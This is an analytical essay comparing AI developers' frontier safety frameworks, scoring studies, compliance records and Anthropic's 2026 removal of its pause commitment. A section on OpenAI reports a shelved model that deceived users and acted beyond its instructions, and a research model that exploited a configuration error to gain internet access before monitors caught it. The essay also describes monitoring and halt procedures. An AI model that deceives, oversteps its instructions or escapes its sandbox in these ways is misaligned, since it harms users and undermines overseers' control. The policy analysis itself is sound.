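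Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold, and it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace. OpenAI's Critical level requires roughly five times the 2024 pace for several months. A developer whose pace of progress had tripled would therefore probably be above Anthropic's threshold but below OpenAI's Critical level, although the two companies use different baselines. Anthropic worded its threshold three ways between February and July 2026 and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

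The safeguards are harder to determine from the texts than the table suggests. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's High level for AI research triggers only security controls, and OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. Astra later reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and comparing the texts in 2025 could not have shown how OpenAI would respond.

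Anthropic's document contains two standards, one for what the company plans to do and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the rare weapons specialist, the industry standard would probably require security meant to withstand well-resourced attackers, at about level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. The company itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to send policymakers recommendations on the most worrying routes to a weapon. A researcher who recorded "Anthropic's security requirement" as a single value would have to choose between the two standards.

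Executives make the final decision at most of the companies. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or risk management committee makes it. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

### How METR's list held up

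In August 2024, METR drew its list of nine components from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its December 2025 count, METR still found all nine in each of the three companies' policies. For the nine companies that came later, METR's tables mark 62 of a possible 81 components as present. Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine, while Cohere has four.

The gaps are concentrated in a few parts of the frameworks. All nine newcomers cover deployment safeguards, accountability and updating, and eight cover weight security. But only six set capability thresholds, five set conditions for halting development, and four promise full capability elicitation.

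The parts that every developer adopted could appear in a company policy on almost any subject. Requirements to find out how dangerous a model is and to act on the answer became rarer. METR's list therefore describes the contents of a typical framework well, but the if-then commitment at the centre of the original design spread less widely than the rest.

The frameworks also differ in which risks they cover. Eleven of the twelve address biological or chemical weapons, but only six name automated AI research as a danger. Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company moved persuasion out of its framework and into other policies. Cohere chose not to cover radiological and nuclear risks or self-replicating models because it considered research on their likelihood still immature.

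Comparing companies that have thresholds with companies that don't would mostly mean comparing stronger models with weaker ones, as it did with Alder and Birch. SaferAI counts none of the three companies without thresholds among the five developers that lead in model capabilities.

METR and SaferAI disagree about which measures xAI's policy contains. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, but SaferAI notes that the final version dropped the specific ones in the draft. METR gives xAI no tick for halting development, while SaferAI puts it in the top group of four, with a score of 50 percent, for a heavily hedged statement that it may shut a system down. If two organisations that read these documents closely can't agree on whether a policy contains a measure, it will be hard to say which companies received the "treatment" in an experiment.

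### Scoring the promises

SaferAI tried to measure how much each framework promises as well as which topics it covers. It based its 65 weighted criteria, divided into four equally weighted groups, on standards from industries with a longer history of managing disasters, such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria include whether a company defines how much risk it will accept, whether anyone outside the company checks its safeguards, and whether staff can report breaches anonymously.

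With twelve companies, that made 780 scores. A company got 0 percent on a criterion if its framework did not mention it, 25 percent for partial treatment, 50 percent for moderate treatment, and 100 percent for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than statements that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

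Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and NVIDIA 16 each, Magic (a start-up that builds coding models) 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 percent. SaferAI also calculated that a framework combining the best treatment of each criterion from the twelve would score 54 percent.

| Group of criteria | Lowest | Highest | Median | Best of the twelve on each criterion |
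|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 7% | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column suggests that parts of the frameworks are weak for different reasons. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. For most such arrangements, at least one AI developer has adopted a decent version that the others could copy. For risk analysis, even the best ideas of all twelve companies combined reach only 39 percent. SaferAI's tentative explanation is that good methods may not exist yet. If so, a legislator could reasonably require better governance now, but would have no proven methods of risk analysis to require.

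SaferAI takes the 54 percent as a sign that stronger frameworks are feasible, but the figure mainly shows that companies can write such promises. The top score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with weaker models can promise a lot if it doesn't expect to have to keep its promises soon. Taking the highest of twelve scores also favors scores that happened to be generous. No company has tried to carry out all the best practices at once.

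The study is more convincing about the gaps that all the companies share. No company gave a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though Anthropic has since written that reviewers of its risk reports may publish anything that isn't confidential.

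A framework without measurable targets is hard to refute. A company that promises "robust" safeguards can later define "robust" to fit almost any result.

A score does not measure whether a company keeps its promises. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which undertook to share test results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which such results are usually reported. A score also does not measure whether the promises would work if kept, because a company earns credit for defining a capability threshold even if it has set the threshold too high to catch anything dangerous.

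The rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which also counts safety practices outside the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

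### Weaker wording, few explanations

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, and both lost points. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. In the final version in August, xAI said it "may notify" law enforcement and removed the commitment to outside testing of safeguards.

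The earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave twice the 2020 to 2024 pace of progress as an example of its AI research threshold. The next version compares the pace with unspecified "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the "appropriate governance function" and merged two cyberattack thresholds into one. Google DeepMind said the revision sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Fewer and broader thresholds might do that, but it is hard to see how removing the number made the AI research threshold sharper.

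SaferAI cautions that a company may weaken its public text while strengthening its internal practice, or may have learned that its original promise was a mistake. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless the company explains each change, as the Seoul commitments were supposed to ensure.

Anthropic does publish a changelog with reasons, and its changes often go in the same direction. In 2024 it dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between its current models and the next threshold, explaining that the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. Its current policy replaces lists of controls for future models, which it had found too rigid, with a requirement to make a strong argument for safety. If three developers separately discovered that fixed numbers were unworkable, legislators should know that before they write numbers into law, but there is much less to learn if the developers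 merely found the numbers inconvenient. Anthropic's explanations at least give outsiders something to check, though the company benefits from the flexibility.

### How the frameworks came to resemble one another

Some of the resemblance is plain copying, which Anthropic wanted. After a year with its first policy, Anthropic wrote that it had aimed to offer an example that might inspire others. G42 promises in its framework to seek outside advice on "capability and safeguards assessments", which is almost exactly Anthropic's phrase, and like Anthropic it provides for anonymous reports of breaches. Microsoft sorts risks into low, medium, high and critical, as OpenAI did in 2023, but this is weaker evidence of copying because computer security teams have long used the same four labels.

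Governments then spread the design. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed nine practices for company policies. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", involves setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to measures at each one, and being ready to pause if the measures are not in place. The name closely resembles that of Anthropic's policy. The Seoul commitments later included much the same steps, so a company that wrote its framework to satisfy them would end up with a design close to Anthropic's even if nobody there had read Anthropic's policy.

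Laws now push developers more strongly toward similar documents, but they have also led OpenAI and Anthropic to each write a second document for legal purposes while keeping the voluntary one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents so that its own policy can stay focused on the worst risks. The legal documents will presumably grow more alike, since they answer the same questions. Any future experimenting is more likely to happen in the voluntary ones, which are free to differ.

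Companies also make their promises depend on what their competitors do. Google DeepMind may justify releasing a model by its "marginal" risk, meaning the risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. SaferAI found such clauses in OpenAI's framework and in version 2.2 of Anthropic's, and Meta's "uniquely enable" test works similarly. The Frontier Model Forum has defended this approach, arguing that a company with fixed thresholds could lose out to competitors with weaker safeguards.

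Clauses that judge a model by how much it adds to existing risk can let standards slide without any developer breaking a promise. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, each allowed to add up to 5 percent to the existing risk. If each adds the full 5 percent, all ten comply and the risk grows by 63 percent. These clauses also make it harder to learn from differences between policies. If Birch loosens its safeguards and Alder responds by loosening its own, Alder no longer shows what would have happened under the stricter policy.

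Anthropic's current version keeps this kind of reasoning but makes it more visible. If the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, and the industry's total risk is high, it has to publish how its models and protections compare with those competitors'. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

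An appendix to the same policy sets out three situations in which Anthropic ties its conduct to that of its competitors:

- Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model past its AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
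- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if it has to.
- There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

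The last of these promises is the closest any framework in the table comes to the final stage of Callander and Harstad's model, in which each district sees what worked in a neighboring district and can adopt it. Keeping the promise would spread good safeguards faster than waiting for a law, but it would also remove the difference between the two companies soon after somebody noticed it. Researchers could still compare Anthropic before and after the change.

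Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the promise applies. It needs strong evidence that a safeguard is better before matching it, and companies publish little such evidence. Costs are easier to compare than benefits, so the clause may work best for measures whose benefits are obvious.

### Twelve frameworks, fewer trials

The shared structure arguably conceals real variety. The same model can cross one company's biological threshold and not another's. SaferAI's scores for the measures that protect model weights range from 0 percent for xAI and Naver to 74 percent for Amazon, which describes its encryption and access controls over nearly three pages. G42 is the only company in the study with a management committee dedicated to these risks. Although all twelve documents have a section on safeguards, anyone studying one of these measures has some differences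 to compare.

The opposing case is that the companies differ mostly in how much they wrote and share the same underlying idea. A developer tests for a short list of dangerous capabilities, adds filters and security when a model gets close to having one, and leaves release decisions to its executives. None of the twelve has tried giving an outside body a binding veto over releases, for instance. If the shared idea has a flaw, such as relying on tests that models can learn to recognise, all twelve companies could have that flaw and none would stand out.

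Copying can make comparisons between companies less informative. Suppose twelve companies use filters to block requests for help with weapons, and a researcher wants to know how well such filters work in general. Outside testers measure the share of attacks that each filter stops, which varies across designs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If every company designed its own filter, the average of the twelve results has a standard error of about 6 points. If only four companies designed filters and two others copied each design exactly, the standard error is 10 points, because testing a copy gives the same result again.

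Real copying is seldom exact. Statisticians describe the partial kind with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if the companies' results are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. When every pair of companies has the same correlation, *n* companies are worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size. With twelve companies and a correlation of 0.3, it is 12 divided by 4.3, or about 2.8. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls to 1.8.

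By the same formula, the first three frameworks were worth 1.9 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3, and the nine that followed added less than one. At that correlation, the total can never exceed 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3, however many more companies publish frameworks. Researchers would therefore learn very little about whether this kind of policy works from another company that starts from the same template, but they could learn a lot from one that tried something quite different.

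Nobody has measured the correlation for safety frameworks, and it will differ by question. It may be high when the question is whether filters resist attack, since developers train similar models and face the same attackers. It is probably lower for the cost of a measure, which depends on a company's size and existing staff. A dozen similar frameworks could therefore be a fair sample for judging costs but a very small one for judging protection.

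The texts are also a poor guide to how correlated the companies' results are, which is the correlation that matters. Companies with the same text may behave differently. Two companies can also have quite different texts but train their filters by the same published method, so an attack that gets past one filter will often get past the other.

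## What company practice shows

Observing a developer that does not follow its framework does not show what the framework does. Suppose Alder, the invented company with the strict framework, would have twelve misuse incidents a year without the framework and six with it, but applies it to only two-thirds of its business. Alder will then have about eight incidents, four in the part the framework covers and four in the rest. An outsider who assumed full adherence would conclude that the framework prevents a third of incidents, when it prevents half where Alder applies it. Learning from a framework therefore requires knowing how fully the company follows it, and most of the evidence on that comes from the companies themselves.

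### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024. Some of the commitments cover the same topics as safety frameworks, although they are not frameworks themselves. Eight of the sixteen companies are also among the twelve that have a framework.

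The researchers used the commitments' own wording to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched the company's own publications and gave a point only if those showed that the company had done what it promised. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

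The average score was 53 percent. The table shows the scores of the eight companies that also have frameworks, next to the scores SaferAI gave those frameworks in 2025.

| Company | Signed | Conduct on White House commitments | SaferAI's score for its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 34% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 18% |
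| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | September 2023 | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | 8% |

The two columns rank the companies in nearly the same order, although one is meant to measure what companies did and the other what they promised. Both studies award points for published text, so a company that writes a lot about itself will do well in both, whatever it does in private. The similar rankings therefore don't show that companies with fuller frameworks behave better.

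Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent, and Apple, which signed alone in July 2024, scored 13 percent. The first two groups both had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. But all six signed in the first group, whose only other member was Inflection, so the effects of signing early, belonging to the forum and being a large developer can't be separated.

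Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and eleven scored zero. A zero could mean that the company did nothing, that it kept its security arrangements quiet for good reason, or that it had few models of its own to protect. Amazon met only one of the three indicators for weight security. A few weeks after the cutoff, it published a framework that SaferAI later scored highest of the twelve on measures to protect weights. Amazon's security may have improved in those weeks, but it seems more likely that the company had written down more of what it did.

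High scores can be just as misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they made no audio or images to watermark. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them.

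The study also could not show whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI might have done the same red-teaming without promising it to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report their actions on each commitment soon after signing, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

### Lapses that Anthropic reported

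A company can also check whether it has followed its own policy. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of the letter of it. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy. Some of its tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy required.

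Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. The late tests matter least, and the missing techniques matter more because testing without them can make a model seem less capable than it is.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed its policy as part of its remedy. It extended the testing interval to six months so that staff would not rush, and reworded or annotated the requirements on autonomy tests and the buffer. In the fourth case, it changed its practice by starting to track weaknesses in its testing techniques. A company can close a gap between its rules and its conduct by changing either one, and a later finding of full compliance will not show which one changed.

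Outside checks have since become more common. Under Anthropic's current policy, according to GovAI, a third party reviews each year whether the company has complied with its main procedural commitments. The reviewer can confirm that a report came out on time, but judging whether the report is correct takes much more work.

### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked of it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In a fuller Wall Street Journal account, quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests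 of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it. She said it was also more inclined to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

A company that ran safety tests only for show would seldom cancel a leading model weeks before its launch, so OpenAI's decision to do so is better evidence that it acts on its tests than any promise would be. The evidence is weaker, though, because OpenAI may have given up little by cancelling. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. The timing was also convenient. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, amid a wider push in the industry to slow development. Reece guessed that OpenAI had arranged the story to lower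 expectations for its developer conference. None of this makes the safety concerns insincere, but a company much less committed to safety might have made the same choice.

It is even less clear what the decision shows about OpenAI's framework. The Preparedness Framework mainly covers dangerous capabilities, while the faults Jain described concern the model's behavior. The two may be connected, because a model that exceeds its instructions is more worrying if it can also break into well-protected systems. Earlier that month OpenAI had placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, where the framework calls for stronger safeguards. But Jain cites no provision of the framework in the quoted remarks. The framework may have required the decision, or safety staff may have applied a standard outside it.

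OpenAI seems to have tried out safety practices before writing them into a policy. On the day of the announcement, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing certain frontier training runs. It described its own guidelines as early and added, "We're working on a framework to codify these practices." Advocates of the experiment claim usually imagine the opposite order, in which a company writes a rule and then tries it out. OpenAI's order doesn't weaken the evidence about feasibility, but it means that the decision was not clearly a trial of any published policy.

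The public also can't tell how strict the standard for release is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users about its coding or a broken search tool, and how it behaves in realistic work settings, along with outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Because companies normally publish system cards only for models they release, the public sees detailed results for models that pass and only a few remarks about those that fail. Nobody can work out the standard from passing results alone. If GPT-6 Astra had deceived users in 2 percent of some set of tests and GPT-6.1 Astra in 3 percent, the standard would be strict. If the second figure were 30 percent, we could infer very little from the decision about how strict the standard was.

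Outsiders also can't see when OpenAI releases a model despite a recommendation to hold it back. Under the 2025 framework, a safety group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership can reject them. The public may hear about it if the leaders agree to hold a model back, but sees an ordinary release if they don't. One shelved model shows that the company can hold a model back, but outsiders can't judge its record on hard cases without knowing how many there were.

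Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. To take over such decisions, a regulator would need the test results and the standard behind them, and the announcement supplied neither.

OpenAI disclosed more about its procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company said its stricter evidence requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence to go ahead. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Monitors follow everything the most capable research models do, and staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training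 and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

This is useful evidence about feasibility. A leading developer halted its most advanced training for about eleven days, dropped a model it had planned to sell, and by mid-November had assigned risk levels to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer can evidently pause briefly and remain competitive. This doesn't show whether a company could withstand a year-long pause, and "slower" is too imprecise for a legislator to weigh against a benefit.

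Outside assessments may reveal some of what is hidden. Two days before that statement, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test or study AI models, will work on site to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If the assessors can publish results for models that OpenAI held back as well as for those it released, outsiders could begin to work out what standard a model must meet for release.

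### What worked at Anthropic

Anthropic's review of its own policy, published with version 3 of the policy on 24 February 2026, is the fullest account of a framework in use. The policy's clearest success was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a four-layer plan for its ASL-3 safeguards. Vetted customers with legitimate needs would get adjusted access. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, would scan requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring would detect misuse that the classifiers had missed, and a response team would deal with newly discovered jailbreaks. Anthropic switched on the safeguards in May 2025 and has been improving them since. It concluded that it had been able to do this alone and "at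 reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3, has described the effort involved. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. Many of these people reported to different managers and had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved this level of protection without something very like its policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

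His account is more useful to a legislator than the phrase "reasonable costs" because it shows what kinds of work a rule would require and which would be hardest for a smaller company. Anthropic also reports that other developers have built similar classifiers against biological weapons. This strengthens the evidence of feasibility because it suggests that the measure doesn't depend on anything unique to Anthropic.

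The same fact makes it harder to credit the policy for the safeguards. Rivals may have built classifiers because of Anthropic's policy or their own versions of it, or because their models were getting better at biology and a disaster would have been terrible for business. In the second case, Anthropic might have built them without the policy. Karnofsky saw the decisions from inside, so his judgment deserves some weight, but he is estimating what would have happened without a policy he helped design.

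Karnofsky's verdict on security is more mixed. The ASL-3 security standard pushed the company to expand its security work faster, and much of that work went into limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to steal a large file of model weights unnoticed. But staff were confused about what the standard required. One reading was achievable but undemanding, and he thought a stricter one was not reasonably achievable.

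Anthropic also narrowed the standard in the month it took effect. On 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working under a state's influence. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic called the revision minor, and protecting weights against one's own skilled employees may well be a much harder problem. Still, the company has shown that it could meet the narrower standard, and a legislator who copied the older wording would be requiring something nobody had tried.

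### Thresholds that would not settle

The capability thresholds worked much less well. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found that models approached a threshold and then stayed in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where nobody could establish whether they had crossed it.

Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick, easy tests it can run, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not convincing evidence that the risk is high. To get better evidence, the company supported a large trial in a real laboratory. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. More than nine months after the ASL-3 safeguards came into force, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked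 compelling evidence of high risk.

A slow laboratory trial can still show that a model has crossed a threshold. If it had found that an older model gave novices a great deal of help, nobody would need to repeat it on a newer one. But a weak or negative result is little evidence that later models remain below the threshold.

The threshold for AI research caused similar difficulties. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required an affirmative case, a document identifying the main risks from models with goals of their own and explaining how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic instead published a report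 on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3 removed that threshold.

Some capabilities are easier to measure against a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, the company concluded that it had. Testers can check whether a model can find a flaw in real software and exploit it in a closed environment, but they cannot do the equivalent with a pathogen. Anthropic's experience therefore counts more against thresholds for biology and automated research than against thresholds in general. A lawmaker could reasonably rely on a test result in one field and on a precautionary rule in another.

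Ambiguity also lets companies interpret results in the way that suits them. GovAI explains that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring a high threshold crossed would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Suppose a test scores dangerous capability from 0 to 100, with a threshold at 50 and a possible error of 15 points either way. If a model scores between 35 and 65, its developer can honestly argue that it has or hasn't crossed the threshold. If crossing only means switching on affordable filters, a cautious company will declare the threshold crossed at 35. If it means a year's delay, the same company may wait for 65. The consequences for the company would then have shifted the effective threshold by 30 points, even though the written one is still 50.

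Anthropic's decisions fit this pattern loosely. It treated its models as if they had crossed the biological threshold, at a time when the safeguards were demanding but nearly ready, and it judged that they had not crossed the research threshold. The evidence also differed between the two cases, so the burden of the safeguards may not have influenced either decision. Even if it didn't, the lesson for regulators is that attaching a severe penalty to an uncertain measurement will bias the measurement, unless someone with less at stake does the measuring.

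Anthropic found that governments had moved slowly and had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth. It blames this partly on the ambiguity, since its own uncertainty left it with a weak case to make to others. This is plausible but hard to test, because the political climate changed in the same years, and governments might have ignored even clear evidence.

### The end of the pause commitment

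Version 3 was Anthropic's response to these problems. The table sets out the main changes, as GovAI and Anthropic describe them.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Pause development and deployment, with an exception if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent safeguards | No promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
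| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one requiring an affirmative case | One threshold, close to the old upper one |
| Safeguards planned in advance | Two levels beyond current capabilities | One level |
| Reports | Mostly on single models | A Risk Report every three to six months on all released models, and on internal models that pose significantly more risk |
| Safety goals | Requirements to meet before going ahead | A public roadmap of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding |

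Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place but dropped its promise to stop if it could not build the next ones in time. That promise had always been conditional. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, and added that Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

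GovAI describes the change as a reversal of the starting point. Previously, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from looser safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because companies know little about each other's protections, and without that knowledge it determines which safeguards apply. The two rules might often lead to the same result if everyone knew what every company was doing. The old rule already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards, which makes the reversal look like a smaller change than it is.

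Karnofsky begins his defence by saying that he wanted the policies to push companies into building safeguards quickly, as well as to serve the prototyping and consensus-building aims he had described in 2024. He argues that a voluntary pause by one company was never a central aim, and he wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of promising one.

Karnofsky also thinks the promise had begun to do harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. People understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers at that point. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of such security "currently not possible". Karnofsky thinks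 an unreachable goal doesn't help staff decide what to do next and tempts them to understate the danger. He prefers ambitious but achievable targets, and offers the protection against jailbreaks as an example of one that worked.

Finally, he doubts that a unilateral pause would achieve much under current conditions. He expects it would make Anthropic look alarmist, and that some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing would be right, but he doesn't trust himself to define them in advance. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

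Critics reply that a company has not made a real promise if it can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. They argue that the pause was the core of an if-then commitment, and that removing it is fundamentally different from adjusting a safeguard based on experience. People had relied on the commitment, and some had defended the company because of it. GovAI reports that many had understood it as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Critics also point out that if a company is cautious only until a rival is less cautious, its caution provides no protection in a race, where it would matter most. Karnofsky answers the charge that the company can change its policy whenever it likes by saying that he first pressed for the revision in February 2025 and that it took a year of hard work.

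GovAI's view of the change was rather negative at first but became more positive. It agrees that the collective action problem is real and prefers an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not have kept. It had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. It particularly values the Risk Reports, because no other developer explains in a structured way why it decided to go ahead, or covers models that only its own staff use. But it expects the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. It also thinks Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, for instance by promising minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

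By 2 April, five weeks after publishing its roadmap, Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals, which were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to write an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. Both actions may prove valuable, but nobody can yet tell whether they made a model harder to steal or misuse. GovAI notes that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports.

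### How far to trust the review

Anthropic has an interest in how readers judge its policy, so the review's admissions of failure would normally be more credible than its claims of success. But one admission needs some care. Anthropic used the finding that thresholds are ambiguous and high-level security is out of reach to justify dropping an expensive promise, so it stood to gain from that finding.

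The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the finding about biology, since the other developers that added safeguards in 2025 had not settled the question either. The claim that Anthropic could not have secured its weights against states within two years depends more on the company's judgment. RAND's view supports the claim for the highest level of security. But Anthropic also turned the level below into a recommendation for the industry, and the argument that this level was too costly to attempt alone is harder for outsiders to check.

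Anthropic's claim about costs is more credible because telling governments that it can run these safeguards at reasonable cost invites them to require the safeguards. Anthropic might do this to burden weaker competitors, but the requirement would apply to Anthropic too, so it would be taking a risk if the claim were badly wrong.

The review contains very little evidence on whether the safeguards reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic reports that its classifiers became more accurate, and Karnofsky reports that the company's models became more resistant to jailbreaks. Jailbreak resistance is a proxy for reduced risk, and outsiders can test it. The review includes no comparable measurement for the security measures, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether those measures would now stop a thief.

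### Learning or a spoiled trial

Anthropic has always called its policy a living document, so a defender can answer that it always planned to revise the policy along the way. Engineers fix a faulty prototype even when the change makes their data harder to interpret, and a company that noticed a dangerous flaw and left it in place would deserve more criticism than one that fixed it. This is a reasonable defense, but its strength depends on whether Anthropic had tried the part of the policy that it changed.

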